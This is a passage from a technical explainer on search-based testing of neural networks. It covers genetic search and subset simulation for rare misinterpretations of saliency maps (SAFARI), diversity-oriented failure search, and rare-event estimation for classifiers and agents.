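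## How does a fitness function lead a genetic search to the worst case?

An auxiliary signal shows which of two neighbours is closer to failing, but a search also needs a way to produce better neighbours from existing ones. SAFARI uses a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on selective breeding. The algorithm keeps a population of altered images, combines good ones in pairs and repeats this for hundreds of generations. The fitness function determines which images count as good, and so which kind of failure the search moves towards.

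### From one generation to the next

Huang and colleagues start with 1,000 random neighbours of the original image. They run the classifier and the explanation tool on each one and compute its fitness. The algorithm then draws pairs of parents at random, favouring fitter neighbours. Always taking the fittest could soon fill the population with near-copies of a few images, and the search might stop improving too early.

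Each pair has two children. In the crossover step, the parents swap a random half of their numbers. In the mutation step, some of the children's numbers change at random, within the limits of the neighbourhood. Parents and children together supply the next generation. The search ends when the fitness stops improving or after a set number of generations. In the main experiments, the limit was 500 generations, or 500,000 queries.

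When the neighbourhood limits the change to each number, crossover can't take a child outside it, because every number comes from a parent within the limit. But a child can exceed a limit on straight-line distance even when both parents are within it. If one parent changes only the first pixel by 1 and the other changes only the second by 1, each is 1 away from the original, but a child that inherits both changes is 1.41 away.

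Crossover helps because two parents may have different useful pixel changes, and a child can inherit both sets. As a rough comparison, under the flat-boundary model, random sampling would need about $5\times10^{13}$ queries to cross a boundary 7.6 standard deviations away, the distance estimated earlier for CIFAR-10.

Suppose instead that a search has a population of 1,000, breeds only from the half with the highest $J$, and replaces the population with their children. The first parents average 0.8 standard deviations closer to the boundary than the whole population, and their children inherit this average. Selection also removes some variation, so later generations gain about 0.6 standard deviations each. The best child would cross the boundary after eight generations, or about 9,000 queries. This estimate assumes that many pixels have small, independent effects on $J$. A real network fits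 that assumption less well, and SAFARI selects less strongly.

### Same class, different explanation

To find a changed explanation under an unchanged class, the search has to maximise the discrepancy $\mathfrak{D}$ while keeping $J$ below zero. Huang and colleagues put both requirements into one number:

$$\mathcal{F}(x') = I_c\,\mathfrak{D}, \qquad I_c = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } J < 0,\\ -1 & \text{if } J \ge 0.\end{cases}$$

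Every neighbour that keeps its class has a positive fitness, and every neighbour that loses it has a negative one. The probability of choosing neighbour $i$ as a parent is then its share of the total:

$$p_i = \frac{\mathcal{F}(x'_i)}{\sum_j \mathcal{F}(x'_j)}.$$

The table works through one generation of four neighbours. All the numbers are invented.

| Neighbour | $J$ | Correlation | $\mathfrak{D}$ | Fitness | $p_i$ by the formula | $p_i$ after subtracting the lowest fitness |
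|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.45 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.47 | 0.31 |
| 2 | −0.30 | 0.625 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.88 | 0.33 |
| 3 | −0.20 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.35 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 4.00 | −4.00 | −4.71 | 0 |

The formula fails here because a probability can't be negative or greater than 1. Subtracting the lowest fitness from all four values gives usable probabilities.

Suppose this selects neighbours 2 and 3, and each image has only four numbers. Their changes from the original, with a limit of 0.03, are

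$$(0.02,\,-0.01,\,0.03,\,0) \quad\text{and}\quad (-0.01,\,0.03,\,0.01,\,-0.02).$$

Swapping the first and last numbers produces the children

$$(-0.01,\,-0.01,\,0.03,\,-0.02) \quad\text{and}\quad (0.02,\,0.03,\,0.01,\,0).$$

A mutation then adds 0.01 to the first child's third number. The result, 0.04, is too large, so the algorithm has to reduce it, for example to 0.03. Two queries show that both children keep their class, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.60. The first child has a discrepancy of 4, above the cut-off of 2.5, so the search has found a misinterpretation that none of the parents showed.

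Neighbour 4 also had a discrepancy of 4, but it had just lost its class. A small step back across the boundary might have turned it into a failure of the required type, yet the fitness function ranks it last. Among neighbours that have lost their class, those with the most different explanations score worst. A penalty that grew with $J$ would keep more of these near misses, but the tester would have to choose the penalty's weight. The strict rule probably does little harm in this search, since nearly all neighbours keep their class.

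Negative fitness matters more when the search maximises $J$ itself, because $J$ starts below zero for almost every neighbour. With values of −0.60, −0.30 and −0.10, the formula gives selection probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the neighbour furthest from the boundary is the most likely parent. Huang and colleagues' searches did reach misclassified neighbours, so their program presumably uses a different rule from the printed one. Anyone repeating the experiments should check this in the released code.

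The choice of repair also affects how fast the search moves. Subtracting the lowest fitness gives neighbours 1 and 3 in the example similar selection probabilities, 0.31 and 0.36. Selection by rank, another common method, could separate them more by giving the four neighbours probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1.

### Wrong class, similar explanation

A search for a similar explanation under a wrong class uses two fitness functions, one after the other:

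$$\mathcal{F}_1(x') = J, \qquad \mathcal{F}_2(x') = -\frac{I_c}{\mathfrak{D}}.$$

The algorithm maximises $\mathcal{F}_1$ until more than half the population is misclassified, then switches to $\mathcal{F}_2$. Since $\mathfrak{D}$ is one over the correlation, $\mathcal{F}_2$ equals the correlation for a misclassified neighbour and the negative of the correlation for any other neighbour.

Using $\mathcal{F}_2$ from the start would lead the search away from its goal. Suppose three neighbours keep their class and have correlations of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. Their fitness values are −0.9, −0.7 and −0.4, so the neighbour whose explanation has changed most scores best. None of these scores shows which neighbour is closest to the class boundary, information that the first stage provides.

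Waiting until half the population is misclassified also gives the second stage many different parents. If the search switched stages after the first misclassification, only one neighbour would have positive fitness, and most later images would probably descend from it.

However, the first stage does not use explanations, so it may gather the population where the class and the explanation both change, while neighbours with a wrong class and a similar explanation lie elsewhere along the boundary. In the second stage, crossover and mutation then have to move the population from one region to the other, and may fail to do so.

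### How bad were the failures?

The table gives the most extreme correlations that the genetic search found, averaged over 100 images. A result counts as a failure if the correlation is below 0.4 and the class is unchanged, or if the correlation is above 0.6 and the class is wrong.

| Dataset | Training | Lowest correlation, same class | Highest correlation, wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary | 0.06 | 0.93 |
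| MNIST | adversarial | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 0.02 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| CelebA | ordinary | 0.08 | 0.86 |
| CelebA | adversarial | 0.55 | 0.81 |

With ordinary training, the averages are well past both cut-offs. This is a strong result because CIFAR-10 neighbours with a wrong class and a similar explanation are far too rare for random sampling to find.

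In the adversarial results, the largest $J$ that the search found averaged −0.16 on MNIST, −0.67 on CIFAR-10 and −0.45 on CelebA, so for at least some images the search never found a misclassified neighbour. It is unclear how the averages in the last column account for those images.

The genetic search sometimes found failures that subset simulation did not. For the CelebA network trained with a Hessian penalty, the genetic search found an average correlation of 0.09 with the class unchanged, while subset simulation's probability estimate fell to the stopping threshold of about $4\times10^{-44}$. Either these failures are extraordinarily rare or subset simulation missed the region containing them, so it is worth running both methods.

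### Comparison with random sampling

Huang and colleagues also compared the genetic search with random sampling, which earlier tests of explanations had used. Each method had $5\times10^5$ samples per image, and the results are averages over 100 images. For this comparison they measured the discrepancy between maps by mean squared error, which can exceed 1. The last column uses the straight-line distance between the maps.

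| Dataset | Numbers per image | Largest error, genetic search | Largest error, random sampling | Ratio | Ratio of largest distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,024 | 1.549 | 0.271 | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 42.436 | 0.589 | 72 | 8.5 |
| CelebA | 12,288 | 3.204 | 0.013 | 246 | 17 |

Mean squared error makes the advantage look larger because it squares every difference. A map that moves 17 times as far has an error 289 times as large. Even measured by distance, the genetic search did much better, and its advantage grew with image size. This fits the geometry of high-dimensional neighbourhoods, but the three datasets also used different networks, so image size may not be the only cause.

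Random sampling is a weak baseline because it doesn't use the results of earlier queries. The same 500,000 queries would be enough to compute 81 complete finite-difference gradients on CIFAR-10 or 20 on CelebA, or to run a long random search of the Square Attack type. The comparison with random sampling shows that feedback from $\mathfrak{D}$ is valuable, but not that a genetic algorithm is the best way to use it.

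*An Evolutionary Algorithm for Black-Box Adversarial Attack Against Explainable Methods* criticises earlier black-box methods for changing individual pixels, which it says takes many queries and works poorly on coarse maps such as those from GradCAM. SAFARI's results support the point about queries but not the one about coarse maps. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-20, its search lowered the correlation between GradCAM maps to 0.004, lower than the 0.017 for Gradient×Input.

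Genetic search can have a much smaller advantage over random testing where failures are easier to find. *In-Simulation Testing of Deep Learning Vision Models in Autonomous Robotic Manipulators* (2024) reports that, in simulations of robot arms, a genetic search found 50% more failures than random search in one task and 26% more in another. These figures are failure counts, not measures of the worst failure, so they are not directly comparable with SAFARI's.

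SAFARI may also have used more queries than it needed. On a CelebA photograph, the correlation levelled off after about 300 generations, and increasing the population above 500 helped little. Running 300 generations with a population of 500 would take 150,000 queries instead of 500,000 and cut the time for LIME on CelebA from 4.3 days to 1.3. Huang and colleagues varied one setting at a time, so the combination might do slightly worse. A search that has levelled off may also be stuck at a local peak, with a worse failure elsewhere in the neighbourhood.

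### Finding more than one kind of failure

A genetic search for the worst case tends to end with a population of similar test cases. This doesn't matter if the tester only wants to know how bad a failure can be, but a developer who plans to repair the system learns little from 1,000 versions of the same fault. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) describes this as a general drawback of falsification methods, which tend to find one failure and leave the others unexplored. To avoid this, *EMBERS* (2026), a method for testing AI research assistants, starts from different questions and changes them in different ways.

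Novelty search rewards a test for being unlike earlier ones. If $b$ describes the system's behaviour in a test, and $b_1,\dots,b_k$ are the most similar behaviours on record, the score is

$$\nu(b) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert b-b_i\rVert.$$

*Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses $k=3$. In its taxi simulation, $b$ consists of the number of actions before the taxi picks up its passenger and the number before it drops the passenger off. If a new run is at distances 1, 2 and 3 from its nearest neighbours, its novelty is 2. This exceeds the threshold of 0.9, so the search adds the run to the archive and compares later runs with it.

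Novelty search can use many queries on behaviour that is unusual but safe. Quality-diversity search adds a measure of failure. MAP-Elites, a widely used version, divides the possible tests into a grid and keeps only the highest-scoring test in each cell. In the driving tests of *Two is Better Than One* (2023), one cell might contain all roads with three turns and a maximum curvature of 0.2, and the algorithm keeps the one on which the car drives worst. A severe failure on a winding road therefore can't displace a milder one on a straighter road. *DeepHyperion* (2021) measures the diversity of failures by counting the cells that contain at least one.

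SAFARI could use such a grid too. Each cell might stand for a part of the photograph that the changed map can highlight, and the search would return the worst failure for each part. The usefulness of these failures would depend on whether the parts correspond to faults a developer would want to distinguish.

Choosing parents more cleverly does not necessarily improve a quality-diversity search. *From Admission to Retention* (Calamita, Mendicini and colleagues, 2026) reports early signs that a new candidate will survive in the archive for many generations. However, a moderate preference for parents with those signs did no better than choosing parents uniformly at random, and a strong preference did worse.

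Another remedy is to make diversity a second objective. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, tested three simulated agents with INDAGO-Nexus, which searches for tests that are both likely to fail and far from those already selected. They compared it with INDAGO, which optimizes only the likelihood of failure. They clustered the agents' recorded movements to count distinct failures. The figures are medians of 50 runs.

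| Agent | Distinct failures, INDAGO | Distinct failures, INDAGO-Nexus |
|---|---|---|
| Parking | 5 | 7 |
| Driving | 3 | 5.5 |
| Humanoid | 1 | 1 |

In the parking task, INDAGO found more failures overall, 14.5 against 10, but more of them were repeats. For driving, the number of distinct failures varied widely between runs of INDAGO-Nexus, with an interquartile range of 6, so a single run could easily find fewer than the median.

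*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off in chatbots and car assistants. Its search rewards distance from earlier failures and replaces some of the weakest tests with the new candidates furthest from the archive. In two hours of safety tests on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, this search found 114 failures on average, compared with 216 for the same search without the diversity measures and 77 for random sampling.

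They then drew samples of equal size from each method's failures and counted how many clusters each sample covered. Across all systems, the diversified search and random sampling both covered 78% of the clusters, and the plain search covered 72%. Random sampling did well because it doesn't tend to return to failures it has already found. But this comparison measures variety per failure, not per query. The plain search's 216 failures might include more types in total than the diversified search's 114, even though each was more likely to be a repeat.

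The number of distinct failures also depends on how finely the tester divides them. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore repeated their comparison in *DreamTest* with every number of clusters from 2 to 40. Their method, which simulates tests in a learned model before running the most promising ones, covered the most clusters at almost every number tried. They also excluded exact replays of known failures, which can inflate the count when a search starts from failures recorded during training. With the same number of simulator runs, their best searches found 29% more new failures than the strongest alternative for parking, 22% more for the humanoid and 79% more for driving.

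## How do intermediate events make a rare failure measurable?

Subset simulation moves a population towards failure in steps. It keeps the population representative at each step and measures the probability of reaching that step from the one before. Multiplying these probabilities gives the failure probability. A genetic search can also find failures by moving a population towards them, but the share of failures among 1,000 bred neighbours depends on how the algorithm selects and breeds them, so it doesn't measure how much of the neighbourhood fails.

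### One rare event as a chain of common ones

The method needs a series of nested events that shrinks down to the failure event:

$$F_1 \supset F_2 \supset \dots \supset F_m = F.$$

A neighbour in $F_i$ is also in every earlier event, so

$$P(F) = P(F_1)\prod_{i=2}^{m} P(F_i \mid F_{i-1}).$$

A probability of $10^{-5}$ is the product of five factors of 0.1. Estimating one of these factors with an error of 9.5% takes a thousand samples, whereas estimating $10^{-5}$ directly with an error of 10% takes ten million.

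Kahn and Harris published the idea, later called multilevel splitting, in 1951 in work on how many particles pass through a material. Au and Beck introduced subset simulation for engineering reliability in 2001. Guyader, Hengartner and Matzner-Løber later described a version of multilevel splitting that sets the levels automatically, and Webb and colleagues adapted that version to neural networks.

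For a misclassification, the events are $\{J \ge L_i\}$, with thresholds $L_i$ that rise to zero. The tester starts with 1,000 random neighbours and computes $J$ for each. If the 100th highest value is −0.31, this becomes the first threshold, since about a tenth of the neighbourhood reaches it. The tester discards the 900 neighbours below it and copies the other 100 at random until there are 1,000 again. The tester then moves each copy around the neighbourhood, keeping $J$ at or above −0.31. The new population represents the part of the neighbourhood above the threshold, and its 100th highest value sets the next threshold.

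The table follows one such run with invented values of $J$.

| Population | Threshold on $J$ | Share that reaches it | Running estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.31 | 0.1 | $10^{-1}$ |
| 2 | −0.20 | 0.1 | $10^{-2}$ |
| 3 | −0.12 | 0.1 | $10^{-3}$ |
| 4 | −0.05 | 0.1 | $10^{-4}$ |
| 5 | 0 | 0.3 | $3\times10^{-5}$ |

In the fifth population, 300 neighbours have lost their class, so the threshold stops at zero and the run ends.

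With labels alone, almost all of the first 1,000 neighbours would tie, so the tester would first have to learn a substitute for $J$.

### Refilling a population

The copies have to spread out without favouring any part of the event. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm does this. From the current neighbour $x$, it proposes a nearby point $x'$ with probability $g(x' \mid x)$ and accepts it with probability

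$$A = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{q(x')\,g(x \mid x')}{q(x)\,g(x' \mid x)}\right\},$$

provided that $J(x')$ is still at or above the threshold. Otherwise the copy stays where it is.

With uniform noise and steps that are equally likely in either direction, the fraction equals 1, so the tester accepts any proposal that lies inside the neighbourhood and above the threshold. For any two points $a$ and $b$ in the event, a move from $a$ to $b$ is as likely as a move from $b$ to $a$, so an evenly spread population stays evenly spread. When a proposal is rejected, the copy stays where it is, and this still counts as a move. If the tester kept proposing until something was accepted, the population would thin out near the edges of the event, where more proposals fail.

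Huang and colleagues print the ratio of the two $q$ values upside down in their appendix. This makes no difference under the uniform distribution they use, but the printed formula gives wrong answers for Gaussian noise.

Tiny steps leave the copies almost identical, and large ones usually land below the threshold. Webb and colleagues aim for an acceptance rate of about 23%. After each round of moves, they halve the step size of any copy below that rate and increase the others' step sizes by 2%.

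Testers can refill a population in two ways, which require very different numbers of queries. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (Kanjilal and Bect, 2026) describes the original way, which runs a short chain of moves from each survivor and keeps every point along it. *Efficient Sampling and Sensitivity Analysis of Rare Transient Instability Events* (2025), a study of power grids, also uses this scheme. With 100 survivors and a target of 1,000 points, each survivor supplies nine new points, which takes 900 queries in total. But neighbouring points on a chain are very similar, so the 900 new points carry less information than 900 independent samples.

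Webb and colleagues instead move all 1,000 copies many times and keep only the last position of each. With 100 moves per copy, one refill takes 100,000 queries, and the final positions are closer to independent.

### When the method beats random sampling

The rest of the arithmetic uses this more thorough refill, with 1,000 samples, a threshold at the top tenth and 100 moves per copy. For a failure probability of $3\times10^{-5}$, there are 1,000 initial queries and four refills:

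$$1{,}000 + 4\times 100{,}000 = 401{,}000.$$

If the samples are independent, the squared relative errors of the factors add up. A factor of 0.1 contributes $0.9/(0.1\times1{,}000)=0.009$ and the final 0.3 contributes 0.0023, so

$$\varepsilon^2 \approx 4\times0.009+0.0023 = 0.038,$$

an error of about 20%. The last column of the table gives the number of random samples with the same error, from the formula for random sampling.

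| Failure probability | Refills | Queries, subset simulation | Relative error | Queries, random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3\times10^{-3}$ | 2 | 201,000 | 14% | 16,000 |
| $3\times10^{-5}$ | 4 | 401,000 | 20% | 870,000 |
| $3\times10^{-10}$ | 9 | 901,000 | 29% | $4\times10^{10}$ |

Subset simulation needs about 12 times as many samples as random sampling in the top row, about half as many in the middle row, and about 1/44,000 as many in the bottom row. For a fixed error, it needs more levels and more samples per level when the failure is rarer, so its total number of samples grows with the square of $\ln(1/p)$ rather than with $1/p$.

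The errors in the table are optimistic because each population descends from the one before. Huang and colleagues derive a limit for the opposite extreme, in which the errors at all levels move together. In this example, leaving out smaller terms, the limit is 43% for a failure probability of $3\times10^{-5}$ and 90% for $3\times10^{-10}$. Even a 90% error is tolerable if the tester mainly wants to know whether a failure is closer to one in a billion or one in a million.

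A threshold at the top tenth is a compromise. If $\rho$ is the share that survives each level, the queries needed for a given error are roughly proportional to

$$\frac{1-\rho}{\rho\,(\ln\rho)^2}.$$

This is lowest near $\rho = 0.2$, which is within the range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Kanjilal and Bect give as standard. It is 10% higher at 0.1, 35% higher at 0.5 and three times as high at 0.01.

### Tests on neural networks

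Webb and colleagues first tried the method on a problem where they could check the answers. A small network with six inputs predicts whether two cars will collide, and other researchers had written 500 properties it should satisfy. The network is small enough for formal verification, which had shown that 172 of the properties have a counterexample and 328 do not.

With 10,000 samples and 1,000 moves per level, the splitting method found a counterexample for all 172. Random sampling with 10 billion samples missed eight of them, the rarest. For the other 328 properties, both methods correctly estimated a probability of zero. (Splitting would otherwise run for ever on these, so it stops once its estimate falls below a chosen floor.)

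A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with about 3 minutes for random sampling. Each refill takes 10 million queries, so estimating even a failure probability of $10^{-10}$ takes about 100 million queries, a hundredth of the 10 billion samples used by random sampling. The comparison is less fair for common failures, because random sampling used all 10 billion samples even when it could have stopped far sooner.

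On larger problems, splitting and random sampling agreed wherever failures were common enough for random sampling to measure. The largest problem involved a network of about two million parameters that sorts colour photographs into 100 classes. Random sampling took about an hour per estimate with five million samples, while splitting took 5 to 15 minutes with a population of 300.

Graded estimates can also reveal side effects of training. Webb and colleagues followed an MNIST network as it learned to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Failures became rarer for changes of up to 0.2 as well, but for changes of up to 0.3 they started becoming more common again after about 20 passes through the training data.

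### SAFARI's intermediate events

Misinterpretations involve both the class and the explanation, so Huang and colleagues had to build their events from $J$ and $\mathfrak{D}$ together. For a changed explanation under the same class, they use

$$\hat F_i = \{I_c\,\mathfrak{D} > \beta_i\}, \qquad \beta_1 < \beta_2 < \dots \le \beta = 2.5,$$

which is the first fitness function of their genetic search with a rising threshold. It is negative for misclassified neighbours, so a positive threshold excludes them all. The correlation between the maps might have to fall below 0.8 at one level, 0.6 at the next and finally 0.4.

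For a wrong class with a similar explanation, the events have to change score partway through. They start with $J$ alone:

$$\tilde F_i = \{J > \gamma_i\}, \qquad \gamma_i < 0.$$

The thresholds rise until they reach the event $\{J \ge 0\}$, which contains all misclassified neighbours. From there the events use the genetic search's fitness function for similar explanations:

$$\tilde F_k = \{-I_c/\mathfrak{D} > 1/\alpha_k\}, \qquad \alpha_k \ge \alpha = 1/0.6.$$

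The required correlation rises to 0.6. A copy that returns to its original class has a negative score and fails the test, so the events stay nested.

The MNIST averages from 100 images show how the two stages combine. Misclassification had a probability of about $2.9\times10^{-11}$, and one misclassified neighbour in 1,300 kept a similar explanation. A typical run would therefore multiply

$$\underbrace{0.1^{10}\times0.29}_{\text{wrong class}}\;\times\;\underbrace{0.1^{3}\times0.75}_{\text{similar explanation}} \approx 2\times10^{-14}.$$

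Unlike the genetic search, subset simulation has to change scores exactly at $J=0$, because it needs the probability of that event as a factor. In principle it also handles the change better, because its population at that point should represent all misclassified neighbours, including any with a similar explanation that a genetic search might have left behind. This advantage disappears if the copies move too little to spread out.

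### Recounting SAFARI's queries

Huang and colleagues compare how many samples each method needs to reach the same error. For changed explanations on MNIST, their efficiency table lists 15,000 samples for subset simulation and 11.3 million for random sampling, about 750 times as many. But these counts appear to leave out the Metropolis–Hastings moves.

The listed 15,000 equals six populations of 2,500. That population size also reproduces the error they report, since five factors of 0.1 and a final 0.48 give a squared error of 0.0184. Their experiments used 250 moves per copy, however, and each move inside the neighbourhood needs a new query. Their own appendix includes the moves when it describes the running time. The initial population and five refills therefore take

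$$2{,}500 + 5\times2{,}500\times250 \approx 3.1 \text{ million queries}.$$

The next table repeats this calculation for every row.

| Dataset and failure | Log probability | Samples listed | Queries with moves | Random samples | Saving with moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, same class, different explanation | −12.25 | 15,000 | 3.1 million | $1.13\times10^{7}$ | 3.6 times |
| MNIST, wrong class, similar explanation | −24.63 | 27,500 | 6.3 million | $1.34\times10^{12}$ | 210,000 times |
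| CIFAR-10, same class, different explanation | −0.79 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | none |
| CIFAR-10, wrong class, similar explanation | −33.54 | 40,000 | 9.4 million | $7.22\times10^{15}$ | $8\times10^{8}$ times |
| CelebA, same class, different explanation | −31.43 | 35,000 | 8.1 million | $9.29\times10^{14}$ | $10^{8}$ times |
| CelebA, wrong class, similar explanation | −70.71 | 80,000 | 19.4 million | $4.68\times10^{31}$ | $2\times10^{24}$ times |

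If the program also moves the copies in one extra round, the top row rises to 3.75 million queries and the saving falls to a factor of three. But proposals outside the neighbourhood need no query, so the true counts could be somewhat lower.

The original refill would use 13,750 queries in the top row, close to the listed figure. But its samples are correlated, so its error would be larger than the listed error. The table therefore combines query counts that match the original refill with errors that match the thorough one.

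The recount hardly affects the case for subset simulation at very small probabilities, but it matters for more common failures and for slow explanation tools. At the speed Huang and colleagues report for LIME on CelebA, computing 8.1 million maps for one photograph would take about 70 days. Extra machines help less than they do with random sampling because, although the copies can move in parallel, each copy's moves have to happen in order, and so do the levels. The case in the last row takes more than 7,000 consecutive rounds of queries.

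### Too few moves, and too many dimensions

Splitting is unbiased if every refill produces perfect samples and the score varies continuously. In practice, refills produce imperfect samples. Webb and colleagues compared their estimates with results from 10 billion random samples on the collision network. The number of moves made little difference when the threshold kept the top tenth of samples. When it kept the top quarter or top half, estimates were biased unless the copies made more moves. Increasing the population from 1,000 to 100,000 had no visible effect.

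Huang and colleagues also found that accuracy depended more on the number of moves than on the threshold. They disagree with Webb and colleagues about the threshold, since keeping the top half usually reduced their error, though it took more computation. Both groups found that rarer failures need more moves. On one MNIST image, 100 moves were enough for a failure with a log probability of −3.87. For a failure that common, random sampling would reach the same error with about 9,200 queries, while the method would take about 250,000 with populations of 2,500.

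The half-space model may explain why rare events need more moves. Most points beyond a distant threshold lie in a thin layer just past it. Under Gaussian noise, points beyond a threshold at 3 standard deviations overshoot it by 0.28 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.13 for a threshold at 7.6. Steps have to be smaller to stay within the thinner layer, so each copy needs more of them to travel the same distance.

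More dimensions make this worse if a single move changes every number in the image. If each number shifts by up to a tenth of the radius $r$, it stays within its limits with probability 0.975. With six inputs, all of them stay within their limits in 86% of proposals, but with the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 photograph, all of them do so in about one proposal in $10^{34}$. For a quarter of proposals to stay within the limits, the maximum shift would have to shrink to $0.0018r$. After 250 moves, a typical pixel would then have drifted by less than 1% of its permitted change, so the ten copies of each survivor would still be nearly the same image.

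*Efficient Sampling and Sensitivity Analysis of Rare Transient Instability Events* addresses this by applying the acceptance rule to each number separately. Numbers that would leave their limits keep their old values, the others take their new ones, and one query then checks the score of the combined proposal. This removes the problem at the edges of the neighbourhood but not the problem of the thin layer. Webb and colleagues needed more moves on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, where 250 gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy.

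*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes each move more effective by following the gradient of the score, but a black-box tester doesn't have gradients.

Another remedy avoids moves altogether. Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, draw each population from several bell-shaped distributions, which they shift and reshape towards failure at every level. Samples from these distributions fail more often than samples from the original one, so importance weights correct the estimate. Helal and Elvira tested the method on a half-space 3.5 standard deviations from the mean, which has a failure probability of $2.33\times10^{-4}$ in any number of dimensions. They compared it with an older importance-sampling variant of subset simulation that uses a single distribution of fixed shape.

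| Dimensions | Older variant | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $5.7\times10^{-4}$ | $2.3\times10^{-4}$ |
| 40 | $1.1\times10^{-4}$ | $2.3\times10^{-4}$ |
| 60 | $2.7\times10^{-6}$ | $2.3\times10^{-4}$ |
| 80 | $5.6\times10^{-12}$ | $2.1\times10^{-4}$ |

At 80 dimensions, the older variant's estimate is too low by a factor of 40 million, and the tester cannot tell this from the estimate alone. The new method's estimate stays close to the true value, partly because the method pulls each distribution's estimated shape towards a round one when there are too few samples to learn the shape.

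It is not clear whether this would work for images. Describing the shape of one distribution takes 3,240 separate numbers in 80 dimensions and 4.7 million for a CIFAR-10 photograph. Helal and Elvira tested their method in at most 100 dimensions and did not compare it with a version that uses Metropolis–Hastings moves. Webb and colleagues chose such moves, as did Huang and colleagues, because importance sampling tends to perform poorly in high dimensions.

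### Losing part of the failure region

A population can also move towards one group of failures and lose another. Kanjilal and Bect built a test case with two standard Gaussian variables in which the system fails if $\theta_1 > 4$ or $\theta_2 > 5$. The first condition accounts for 99% of the failure probability, but their score improves quickly as $\theta_2$ grows from zero and only slowly as $\theta_1$ does. The early thresholds therefore favour samples with a large $\theta_2$, and the population loses the samples that would have led to $\theta_1 > 4$. A run that finds only the failures with $\theta_2 > 5$ gives an estimate about 100 times too low.

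Their solution divides the space into sectors by direction from the centre and sets a separate threshold in each. It keeps the best fifth of the samples in every sector, so no direction is lost early. The table compares 10,000 runs of each method. Its typical error is the root-mean-square error on a logarithmic scale, converted to a multiplicative factor.

| Method | Samples per level | Queries per run | Average estimate | Typical error |
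|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 500 | 4,527 | $3.2\times10^{-5}$ | factor of 78 |
| Two sectors | 500 | 4,816 | $3.6\times10^{-5}$ | factor of 3.2 |
| Standard | 4,000 | 29,347 | $3.3\times10^{-5}$ | factor of 5.1 |
| Two sectors | 4,000 | 37,845 | $3.3\times10^{-5}$ | factor of 1.5 |

The true value is $3.2\times10^{-5}$, so the standard method's average estimate is almost exactly right. Most runs give estimates that are far too low, but a few give very high ones that raise the average. A tester who runs the method once will probably get an estimate that is far too low.

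The benefit depends on where the sectors lie. When one sector contained the main region and half of the smaller one, the typical error was again a factor of about 76. Dividing space by the sign of every variable, an obvious default, would create about $10^{925}$ sectors for a CIFAR-10 photograph. Kanjilal and Bect suggest finding the sectors during the run by clustering the samples, but they have not yet tested this.

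The paper's other example has four equally likely failure regions. The standard method missed some of them but still estimated the total failure probability well, because the regions it kept were just as likely as the ones it lost. Using sectors found all four regions but made the estimate slightly less accurate. An accurate estimate therefore doesn't prove that the tester has seen every kind of failure.

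In *An Efficient Multiple-Point Active Kriging Method for Reliability Assessment*, Gouda, Battisti and colleagues (2026) cluster the surviving samples at each level and draw new ones around every cluster, choosing the number of clusters from the data. On a two-dimensional problem with disconnected failure regions, they report an error of 5%, compared with 26% for standard subset simulation.

The reference value, $3.35\times10^{-3}$, comes from 120,000 random samples, so it has an error of about 5%. Helal and Elvira obtained $3.48\times10^{-3}$ for the same test function from 10 billion samples. The clustering method's estimate is only 1% above that value, and the standard method's is 29% below it. But the standard method used just 600 queries, which would give an error of about 30% even with independent samples, so its low estimate does not show that it lost a region. The clustering method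 needed only 27 queries on average because it also learns a model of the system that takes little compute to run. Clustering alone would not reduce the number of queries that far.

### Levels fixed in advance

Some testers want thresholds with a practical meaning instead of ones set by the samples. In *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control*, López (2026) splits simulations of a wireless network at stages such as degraded service and failure to recover. A simulation that unfolds over time needs no Metropolis–Hastings moves, because the tester can save each run when it reaches a stage, copy it, and let the copies continue with fresh random events.

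Fixed levels can be much harder to pass than expected. If only 1% of runs get from one stage to the next, a population of 100 has a 37% chance of losing every run there, in which case the estimate is zero. López therefore keeps launching copies at each stage until both attempts and successes reach their required minimums, or the total budget runs out. The factor for that stage is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. Stopping in response to the results adds a small bias, which shrinks as the required minimums grow.

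## What can guide the search when the outcome is only pass or fail?

Subset simulation and the genetic search both need a score that changes as cases get closer to failure. Some tests return only pass or fail, such as whether a simulated robot fell over. A tester could get the missing score from a failure predictor, a model that quickly estimates how likely each case is to fail. But training the predictor requires examples of failures, and the tester has few or none.

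Uesato and colleagues faced this problem with their simulated humanoid. After just under 300,000 training episodes, a typical version of its controller failed once in every 110,000 episodes. Running it for another 300,000 episodes would have produced about three failures, too few to train a predictor.

### Learning from weaker versions

One solution is to learn from earlier versions of the same agent, which fail far more often. Training already records where each episode started and how it ended, so this takes no extra runs.

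The approach was tested on two tasks. In one, the agent drives a car around a randomly shaped track and fails if it hits a wall. In the other, it must keep a humanoid standing from a random starting pose and fails if the head drops below 0.7 metres. The predictor takes the track or pose, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions, and returns a probability of failure.

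Suppose this probability is the product of two parts:

$$f(x,\theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta),$$

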